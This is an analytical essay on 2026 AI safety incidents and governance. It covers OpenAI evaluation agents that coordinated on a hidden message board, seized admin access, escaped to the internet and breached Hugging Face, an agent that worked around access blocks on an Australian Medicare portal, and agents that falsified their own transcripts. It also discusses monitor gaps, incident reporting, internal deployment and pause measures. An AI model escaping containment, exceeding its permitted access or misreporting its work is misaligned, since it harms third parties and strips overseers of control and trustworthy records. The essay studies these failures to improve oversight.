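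This happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The company was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require exploiting software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without general internet access. Most of the later activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

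OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives a detailed chronology. On May 12, during an earlier training run, an agent used a shared internal service to leave a message for other agents. Others found the message and added their own. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet through the same service. Around then, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access.

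The next warning came on June 27, when a security tool detected unusual scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Agents had gained administrator access to the shared service the day before, and kept using it for another week.

Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the service and made it unavailable. Another alert followed on July 5, and this time responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control. They shut down the service, revoked credentials and rebuilt it. On July 6, OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and by early July 8 agents had reached the internet again.

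OpenAI's responders had repaired the service quickly, but they hadn't removed the agents' reason for trying to escape it. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it did not yet understand the broader implications for containment and alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend). The leaders responsible for the July 5 response also didn't know about the message board or how important the agents' communication was.

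Responders had already connected an ExploitGym run to the board on June 27. The July responders therefore lacked information from other incident responders, as well as from the team that had noticed the board in May. With a shared record of incidents, they might have seen that this was the third warning in six weeks.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

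On July 19, at 12:03 UTC, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual use of credentials inside its systems. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets, such as stored credentials, from one of OpenAI's internal services. On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably involved and announced this publicly on July 21.

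OpenAI took eight days from the start of the intrusion to detect suspicious activity and one more to identify the intruder. But the intrusion began 46 days after the late-May sighting, 14 days after the on-call staff let the run continue, and six days after OpenAI opened a security incident. Acting on those warnings would have helped more than identifying the intruder a few days sooner.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely accepts this. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a post on the same day it used "should have" instead of "could have".

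The on-call staff deserve some sympathy, because an agent that scans a network during a hacking test may seem to be doing what the test requires. Stopping every such run would ruin a lot of legitimate research. A better rule would be to stop a run whenever an agent acts outside its assigned target, even if the staff think they understand why. That rule would have applied on June 27 without requiring anyone to predict an attack on another company.

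### What the monitors could and couldn't detect

OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a program reads a model's written reasoning and actions and flags possible misconduct. The company monitored many of its most advanced training runs and a large majority of its internal coding agents, but had not turned the monitors on for these evaluations. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the research model could do.

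OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have detected the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That seems plausible, since some agents wrote openly that they were probably acting without authorisation. But OpenAI knew what the agents had done when it improved the monitors used in its review, and a monitor tuned on an incident should do well when tested on the same incident. A better test would use a kind of misconduct that the system's designers had never seen.

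The outside investigation, by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, found another weakness. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers July 7 to July 13. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

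Agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own work, because they wrongly believed that the test's automatic scorer would read them. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, at least one passage misrepresented what an agent had done, though all the falsifications they found were small. A company still can't rely entirely on a monitor that reads an agent's transcript if the agent can change it. It also needs records that the agent can't reach, such as logs of network traffic kept on a separate system. The alerts of June 27 and July 19 both came from a security tool rather than from a program reading the agents' reasoning.

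Wijk and colleagues acknowledged several limits to their work. They spent six days at OpenAI, could not see a small part of the relevant activity, and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their published report, but they found no important removals beyond those noted in it. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs, or the sightings in May. Most of the public evidence about why the early warnings failed therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

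There is good reason to let outsiders investigate the company as well as the model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. With that many cases, an investigator could look for causes that several companies share, while a company studying only its own incidents might treat each as bad luck.

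### Stopping first and checking afterwards

OpenAI has since changed how it handles serious alerts. Its system is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, and those responders can end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false.

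The most important change is that responders must have good evidence that an alert is false before they let a run continue. On June 27, the on-call staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. If the new rule had applied on July 19, responders would have paused the run by about 12:33, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

OpenAI is also developing severity levels for suspicious behaviour by models, including attempts to bypass boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. With these levels, staff wouldn't have to decide whether a message board was a security or an alignment issue before reporting it. The company is building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, which is sensible because an on-call employee may be asleep or busy.

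These rules work only with enough staff. Suppose a developer monitors one million agent runs a day, and the monitor wrongly raises a severe alert for one run in 10,000. Responders would receive 100 false alerts a day. If each took half an hour to check, the false alerts alone would take 50 hours a day, or more than six eight-hour shifts. If the developer has only two people on call, they will either pause a lot of harmless work or start dismissing alerts too quickly.

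A better monitor would reduce this burden, but OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing power a run needs. OpenAI requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra-class models, the requirement also covers other work with tools.

The capability limit reduces the burden of monitoring, but it still relies on OpenAI judging a model's ability correctly. OpenAI failed to monitor the research model because it underestimated the model, and it could make the same mistake with a future model near the new limit. OpenAI says it aims to monitor all work in which models have tools. Until then, it would be safer to monitor any model whose ability is uncertain and remove the monitoring later if tests justify it.

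### Reporting that the company has broken its own rules

The ordinary route can fail if a manager ignores a warning or a safety officer approves a launch without a required test. Anthropic has a separate process for employees to report possible breaches of its safety policy.

Staff can report a breach anonymously or under their own names. Anthropic has to give them more than one person to report to, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. The company promises to investigate promptly, record the report and the investigation's findings, and take proportionate action if the evidence supports the report. It also promises to protect the person who made the report from retaliation.

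The choice of recipient is valuable because a warning can get lost at every step. If serious reports have to pass through five people, and each person passes on 90% of those they receive, only 59% will get through (0.9⁵). If the employee also sends the report by a second, independent route with the same chance of success, at least one copy will arrive about 83% of the time. Reporting straight to a director would probably work even better, since it involves fewer steps.

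If the report concerns the conduct of the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. This prevents the officer from being the only person to judge a complaint about themselves. Anthropic has no similar express rule for complaints about the chief executive. The alternative executive may well report to the chief executive, so an employee with such a complaint might reasonably want a director to receive it from the start.

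Anthropic's board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company couldn't substantiate. If the company substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly, and it may also inform the public. The quarterly update is a useful check on managers who dismiss reports too easily, but a director might not hear about a dismissed report for almost three months, and by then the model may already have a successor.

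California's SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for employees who work on the most serious risks. The developer must give an employee who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation. Without these updates, the employee couldn't tell whether the company was investigating or had forgotten the report.

Anthropic's process covers possible noncompliance with its policy, but many worrying events wouldn't qualify. An engineer who saw agents leaving messages for one another in May might not have been able to name a broken rule. A company therefore needs a second channel where employees can report strange or dangerous AI behaviour without alleging misconduct. This would also be easier to use, because reporting a peculiar agent is much less awkward than accusing a senior colleague.

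Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements (which forbid someone from criticising the company) to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Going public is a useful last resort if internal routes fail. But an employee who has to contact a journalist before anyone will investigate has already lost time, and may not know which technical details are safe to publish.

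### The Australian Medicare portal

Reporting to people outside the company can also stall after staff have found an incident. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had given the agent the task of researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent worked around the restrictions.

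OpenAI discovered the access on August 11, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the discovery came from a wider review of the models' behaviour after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on September 10. The government announced the incident on September 24, Australian time.

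The dates for the two incidents show delays at different stages.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access began | July 11 | June 18 |
| OpenAI detected or discovered suspicious activity | July 19, after 8 days | August 11, after 54 days |
| OpenAI notified the affected organisation of its role | July 20, after 1 more day | September 10, after 30 more days |
| The public learned of OpenAI's role | July 21, after 1 more day | September 24, after 14 more days |
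| Total | 10 days | 98 days |

The comparison makes OpenAI's response to Hugging Face look slightly better than it was, because Hugging Face had already found the intrusion, announced it and replaced some of the stolen credentials. Once OpenAI asked about those credentials, the two companies could compare their evidence within hours. Nobody in Australia had noticed the access to the portal, so OpenAI had to work out the facts without that help. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said his government would also investigate why its systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

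The 54-day delay before discovery was mainly a failure of detection. OpenAI knew about the activity for the next 30 days, which it said it spent "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was necessary, because a false report could waste the government's time and OpenAI needed to know which agencies to contact.

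But OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning while it continued investigating. It had done something similar in July, when it contacted Hugging Face about the credentials before it fully understood what had happened. An early message would also have let Services Australia examine its own records, which OpenAI couldn't see. The government might have answered some of the questions OpenAI spent the month investigating.

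OpenAI sent its notice to a public mailbox that researchers normally use to report security flaws. Services Australia did not inform the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity and intelligence agency, until September 15. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays in Canberra. A developer could avoid much of this delay by keeping a list of emergency contacts at national cybersecurity agencies and phoning one of them as well as emailing.

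The damage appears to have been small. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor. The low impact doesn't justify the delay, because nobody could be sure what the agent had read or changed until somebody had checked the portal's records.

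### Legal deadlines

Laws in California, New York and the European Union set deadlines for reports to public authorities, but not all of them applied when these incidents occurred.

| Rules | Time allowed for the first report | Status in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | In force since January 1, 2026 |
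| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Not yet in force; takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | Duties in force since August 2, 2025; the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026 |

Under the Code, companies have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period begins when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A company can send an incomplete first report and add to it later, as OpenAI could have done for Australia.

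A reporting deadline means little without a definition of what a company has to report. In California, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The term also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This last category excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

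Lawyers could argue about whether this covers the Hugging Face incident. Some agents falsified their transcripts, and together they got around OpenAI's controls. This happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI designed it to measure hacking rather than deception of OpenAI. The Medicare incident probably falls outside the Californian definition, since the agent caused no known injury and the portal held only aggregate information.

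Deciding when the period begins is also difficult. If OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face incident on July 20, a five-day limit would have ended on July 25 and a 15-day limit on August 4. OpenAI announced the incident publicly on July 21, before both dates, though a public announcement doesn't replace a report to the authorities. If the period had begun with the alert of June 27, 15 days would have ended on July 12, during the attack. OpenAI had the alert in June but didn't understand it, and a company can't file a useful report about an incident it hasn't recognised.

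For the Medicare portal incident, the 72-hour limit would have ended on August 14, counting from discovery, the five-day limit on August 16 and the 15-day limit on August 26. OpenAI notified Services Australia on September 10, after all three dates. That doesn't show that OpenAI broke the law, because New York's law wasn't in force and the other two may not have covered the incident. All three laws also require reports to the relevant authorities rather than to the organisation whose system an agent entered, so OpenAI could have met the Californian and European deadlines without notifying Services Australia.

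A developer can fill this gap by setting its own deadline. It could require staff to send a provisional warning to any affected organisation within 72 hours of finding credible evidence of unauthorised access, even if they don't yet know the cause or full extent. The warning should name the system, the dates and a person who can answer questions. Some false alarms are acceptable because they take up only some hours of a government's staff time, whereas a government that isn't warned may leave the same vulnerability open for another month.

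## Models used inside the company before release

Most of the agents' activity in the Hugging Face intrusion came from a research model that never had customers, so rules that take effect at release would not have applied to it.

Several months can pass between a company's public releases, and its staff use unreleased models in the meantime. Anthropic is the best-documented case. The Indian Express reports that employees with access to the most capable internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, but employees who give such answers clearly rely on the model for their daily work.

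Public releases can also give a misleading idea of a company's progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included. Some of those models may never reach customers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic has no plans to release an internal model called Model 2.

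### The argument for governing internal use

Apollo Research argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), before most of these events, that companies would use their most advanced systems themselves before anyone else did, because a model that speeds up research helps them build the next one. Safety policies, laws and outside testers mostly focus on release, so the most capable systems may run for a long time with the least outside scrutiny.

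Apollo worries about two outcomes. In one, a model with goals its developers didn't intend works on its successor's code, training and testing. It could pass on its goals or weaken the monitoring, and the problem would become harder to detect with each generation. In the other, a few people at one company gain a great deal of power from systems that no government knows about.

The report proposes several controls:

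- Companies should extend their safety policies to internal deployment, and test for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers.
- An internal usage policy should set out which people and which AI systems may use a model, for what purposes and with what permissions.
- A technical team should apply these rules, and an oversight board should supervise the larger decisions.
- Companies should give selected outsiders, including governments, information about their internal systems.
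- Companies and governments should plan together for emergencies.

Internal use is arguably safer than release because a company knows its employees, can record everything they do with a model, and can switch the model off without breaking a contract. This is a good answer to worries about misuse if the company actually applies its safeguards internally. The Next Web reports that Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but that the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats, 133 million in total, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report.

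The objection is much weaker when the risk is sabotage by the model. An internal agent may be able to reach training code, security systems and the weights of other models, which no customer's agent can. The Hugging Face case also showed that the damage can spread outside the company. Outsiders have begun to examine this risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part voluntarily, so the arrangement depends on their willingness to continue.

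### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Anthropic includes an internal model in its Risk Reports if the model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models in an earlier report. It automatically includes any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This is the clearest part of the rule because a company can more easily check how it is using a model than measure the resulting risk.

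Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these two kinds than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. That determination may come long after staff began using the model. If they start on March 1 and the company reaches its determination on May 1, it can publish on May 31, after 91 days of use, and still be on time. If the company never makes the determination, the 30-day rule does not require it to publish an analysis.

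The rule for internal models leaves out chemical and biological weapons, which the corresponding rule for public releases includes. The omission makes sense if the main danger comes from malicious customers, but less so if someone steals the weights, because the thief gets the unreleased model without the safeguards Anthropic would have added for customers.

If Anthropic deployed a model internally between two Risk Reports, and the model falls within their scope, the next report must also discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still appears reasonable given what the company has learned since. This is useful because people who expect to explain a decision in public tend to keep better records of it, but a later review can't prevent a bad deployment. The August report appeared on August 14, so the next one could come as late as mid-February 2027. If staff began using a new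 model in September, they could have it for five months before that review, although the 30-day rule might require an earlier analysis.

OpenAI's legal framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, is narrower. OpenAI applies its processes to internal models only "in some cases", and only to the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The framework has three tiers for this kind of risk, which it calls loss of control. At the second tier, a model can reliably evade many detection methods, including monitors that read its reasoning. At the third, it can do so while carrying out long plans and acquiring resources against active opposition. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

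For risks other than the oversight risk, OpenAI relies on its Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards during development only at the "Critical" level, and on its newer practice of reviewing each model before internal use. The review could cover far more than the framework OpenAI publishes to satisfy the law. But OpenAI described the review in a blog post, and a company can change a practice more quietly than a legally required framework.

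### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so several of its duties begin only at release. Other duties cover internal use. Large frontier developers must explain in their published frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also describe how they review their safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company.

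The developer has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and reports to the office. Officials can therefore learn about a dangerous internal model that the public doesn't know about, but how much they learn depends on what the developer includes in the summary.

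SB 53 gives circumvention of oversight as one example of a risk from internal use, but the wording on internal use in OpenAI's framework covers only that risk. An internal model that could help an employee plan a biological attack would fall outside OpenAI's wording but could well fall within the statute's. OpenAI may address that risk elsewhere, and the statute applies regardless of what the framework omits.

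The EU's AI Act places its duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the Union, so it is hard to apply to a model that never leaves the company. For models that do reach the market, the Code of Practice also covers development. Signatories must protect the weights against theft by insiders and by the models themselves, and their Model Reports must describe how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The AI Office would learn that a released model had helped train its successor, but it might not learn about the successor itself until the company prepared to sell it.

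### Before staff get access

Anthropic's August Risk Report describes a review that the company carries out before it deploys a model internally. The company's policy does not expressly require this review. The closest provision requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve "relevant" deployment decisions. Including the review in a Risk Report gives it some force, because Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with the safeguards it describes there or to report noteworthy changes. If the review counts as one of those safeguards, Anthropic could shorten it but would have to report the change later.

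Some faults appear only when people give a model real work, but a review at this stage must decide whether to allow that work before those faults can be seen. OpenAI had this problem with the model for long tasks whose failures its evaluations had missed. In July 2026, it disclosed that it had suspended internal use of the model and later restored it.

The episode supports both sides of the argument about internal deployment. Staff use exposed the failures before any customer had the model, and OpenAI could withdraw it without disrupting anyone's business. But until then, the model was working inside a company that had judged it safe enough on the basis of incomplete tests. The sensible response is to expand internal access in stages, as companies already do with customers. A few employees could first use the model on work where it could do little damage, with close monitoring and no access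 to training systems. The developer would decide beforehand which kinds of behaviour would end the trial, and add people and permissions as evidence accumulated. Before restoring a suspended model, it should also show that its tests now catch the behaviour that led to the suspension.

Controls on internal agents were still incomplete in the summer of 2026, even at companies that had worked on them for some time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, reported that the company had expanded its offline monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents and was building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. An employee could do this by choosing the wrong setting, which would leave the agent without the protections that a customer's agent would have.

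### Models that speed up AI research

Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that can automate research because they speed up progress toward the other thresholds. If a model shortens the time needed to build its successors, dangerous abilities in biology or hacking may arrive sooner, leaving the company less time to prepare.

The threshold can be met in either of two ways, and the first is the replacement of Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which Anthropic sets two conditions:

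- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. It compares this with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity. The cause must be such that a continuing trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

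Doubling the rate of progress here means making two normal years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year Anthropic uses three times as much computing power as the year before and its methods become three times as efficient. Together, these produce a 9-fold gain in effective scale. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Simply doubling the 9 to get 18 would set the threshold far too low.

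In this example, AI help with research would have to triple the pace of improvement in methods to double the overall pace of progress. If computing power still grows threefold, methods must become 27 times as efficient to reach 81, which is three normal years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

Under a July 2026 revision, Anthropic does not consider the threshold met if AI help only keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed sharply, even though the models would then be doing a great deal of the work. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend might simply stay steady. The reasoning is sound for that purpose, but it means a company could come to depend heavily on its models for research, with the opportunities for sabotage this creates, without meeting the threshold.

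Anthropic also tracks that dependence by estimating how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Also in September, the company reported that it had found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI.

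These findings are compatible because the 26% is a share of the work, while the threshold concerns the speed of the result. If Claude's share took no time and people did the remaining 74% at their usual pace, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). AI might add more by running experiments that nobody would otherwise have attempted, but experiments need computing power, and faster researchers may just wait longer for it. That may be why employees claimed to be 12 times as productive while their company's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast. A jump over six months is also too recent to establish a sustained trend.

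### From "not yet" to "met"

The evidence behind Anthropic's judgments on this threshold has changed repeatedly. In February 2026, its models had already saturated most of its autonomy tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The group was small, and its members were judging their own company's product.

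In August, Anthropic again concluded that the threshold had not been met, but SiliconANGLE quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before. The public version of the Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall acceleration above 2 was plausible.

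METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then. However, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had not carried out the investigation, as thinking in light of later evidence that the line "has already been crossed".

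The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance, and nobody can measure progress that precisely. The plausible range around METR's later estimate of 1.9 includes both figures. With data this imprecise, a strict reading of "observe" would let a company wait until the acceleration was beyond dispute, by which time the faster models would already exist.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market launch. In the first, filed on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had happened in the past and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on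 what it had observed from current models.

This filing is the likely source of a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary, dates the company's notice to the day before its shares began trading on November 19. The newspaper may have meant a later notice, since Anthropic had also promised a separate report on its position under the policy. In either case, the provision involved is the one on dramatic acceleration, and Anthropic relied on the word "expect".

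The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the filing, gives the opposite answer for that model, though it calls the assessment uncertain. The two are consistent because a company can expect its next models to double the pace even if its current one has not. Using expectations is also sensible, because benchmark results describe research that finished months ago and security takes a long time to improve. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or the date, and Zinner notes that forecasts for future models were among the material Anthropic had kept out of METR's report.

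### What the determination obliges Anthropic to do

Anthropic's policy lists the company's plans for this threshold:

- It will complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers in the world.
- It will reach an "eyes on everything" state, with logs of all critical AI development. AI will search them for security threats, for worrying behaviour by staff or models, and for training that departs from the company's published principles for Claude.
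- It will assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their internal workings, and will test its own auditing methods by trying to defeat them.
- It will make its internal search for jailbreaks more effective than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes together. (These programmes pay outsiders for finding weaknesses.)
- It will publish Risk Reports on the progress of this work, with review by at least one qualified and disinterested outside party.

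According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on October 6 the company met a related goal of matching or beating its bug bounty participants with an automated system, almost three months early. That goal covered the classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, but the policy covers deployment safeguards in general, so some work probably remains.

Nothing on the list requires Anthropic to stop training or using a model, though the company later delayed its next release. The policy also sets no deadline for completing the measures once the threshold is met. The policy's more demanding standards are recommendations for the whole industry. Under these, a developer would have to make a strong argument that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer would probably need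 an internal usage policy, as Apollo proposed, and separate compartments for sensitive work. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

The November determination also makes it unclear whether some of Anthropic's other duties apply. These duties apply only to a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. They include the compulsory outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports, and a promise to delay development under certain conditions if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors. If the threshold is met because Anthropic expects a model to cross it, it is unclear whether any existing model is highly capable. The promise to delay also covers a model that Anthropic will "imminently develop", so it might apply now. The rule on outside review doesn't mention future models. The separate plan for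 outside review makes up for most of that omission, but Anthropic should state which reading it follows.

A forecast about future models does not trigger the 30-day rule. But if Anthropic reached its determination partly because a model already in internal use posed significantly greater risks, it would have until December 10 to publish an analysis of that model.

### Objections and the company's answer

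On November 18, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a statement condemning Anthropic's pursuit of AI that can build itself. Techkoll lists the writer Steven Pinker and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf among the signatories. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improvement was the company's competitive advantage.

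The prospectus gives some support to the second half of the charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making self-improvement the core business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. But Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that the founders' letter to investors acknowledged that safe development might require a slower pace. Anthropic's policy, which predates the statement, gives its general reason for not stopping alone: if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. That argument depends on what competitors would do.

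Other critics object to the secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded the day it was published, before the institute's statement. In the post, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

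This justifies withholding the methods behind the speed-up, but not an estimate of its size. If Anthropic said its central figure was just below 2, instead of only saying it was less than 2, a competitor would learn almost nothing useful, but a reader trying to judge how close the company was to its own threshold would learn a lot. Mowshowitz often criticizes Anthropic harshly, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he credits it with revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose.

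McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. As a co-founder, he is probably harder to dismiss than an ordinary employee, which matters if he ever has to refuse the chief executive. But he is also more invested in the company's success than an outsider would be, and he helps decide when an internal model has become dangerous enough to tell the public about. An outside reviewer with access to the unredacted forecasts could check that judgment without revealing the research methods to competitors.

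## Restricting, pausing and withdrawing a model

A developer that finds a model too dangerous as it stands can respond with anything from a tighter filter to withdrawing the model from all users. Companies often call the steps in between a "pause", a temporary halt to training, testing, internal use or release. The term is unclear unless the company states which of these it has stopped.

### What each response leaves running

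| Response | How soon it works | Main cost | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards | Hours for an existing filter, weeks for new training | Blocked legitimate work and extra computing power | The model, for all its users |
| Narrower access | Almost at once if the developer hosts the model | Excluded customers, some of them defenders | The model, for approved users and staff |
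| Halted internal work | Minutes for one run, longer for a whole company | Lost research time | Customers' use of released models |
| Halted training | Minutes, if the shutdown works | Idle computers and a smaller lead | Every version already trained |
| Delayed release | At once | Lost revenue | Training and internal use |
| Withdrawal | Minutes to hours if the developer hosts the model | Customers' products change or stop working | Internal use, unless the developer halts that too |

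Developers often need several of these responses together, because halting training doesn't affect versions that customers already have, and agents already running inside the company can continue when a release is delayed. Withdrawal is easiest when the developer can return to an older version, which is called a rollback. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025 after an update made it too flattering. Developers can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

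Stronger safeguards disrupt customers least, but they only reduce the chance of harm. On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attempts succeeded independently at those rates, a user who made five would have a 36% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once, compared with 93% for Sol. The remaining risk explains why OpenAI also uses classifiers and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

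Narrower access more reliably prevents misuse by strangers, but it also excludes people who would use the model well. OpenAI initially gave Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defensive work later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company acknowledged the limits would stop some agencies and businesses from repairing their own systems. The limits would not affect attackers who had another capable model.

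A developer can halt internal work faster by stopping everything than by trying to keep the harmless parts running. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused all research-cluster runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company soon restored a more restricted way to run code, and then had to decide for each workload whether it could safely resume.

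### GPT-6 Astra

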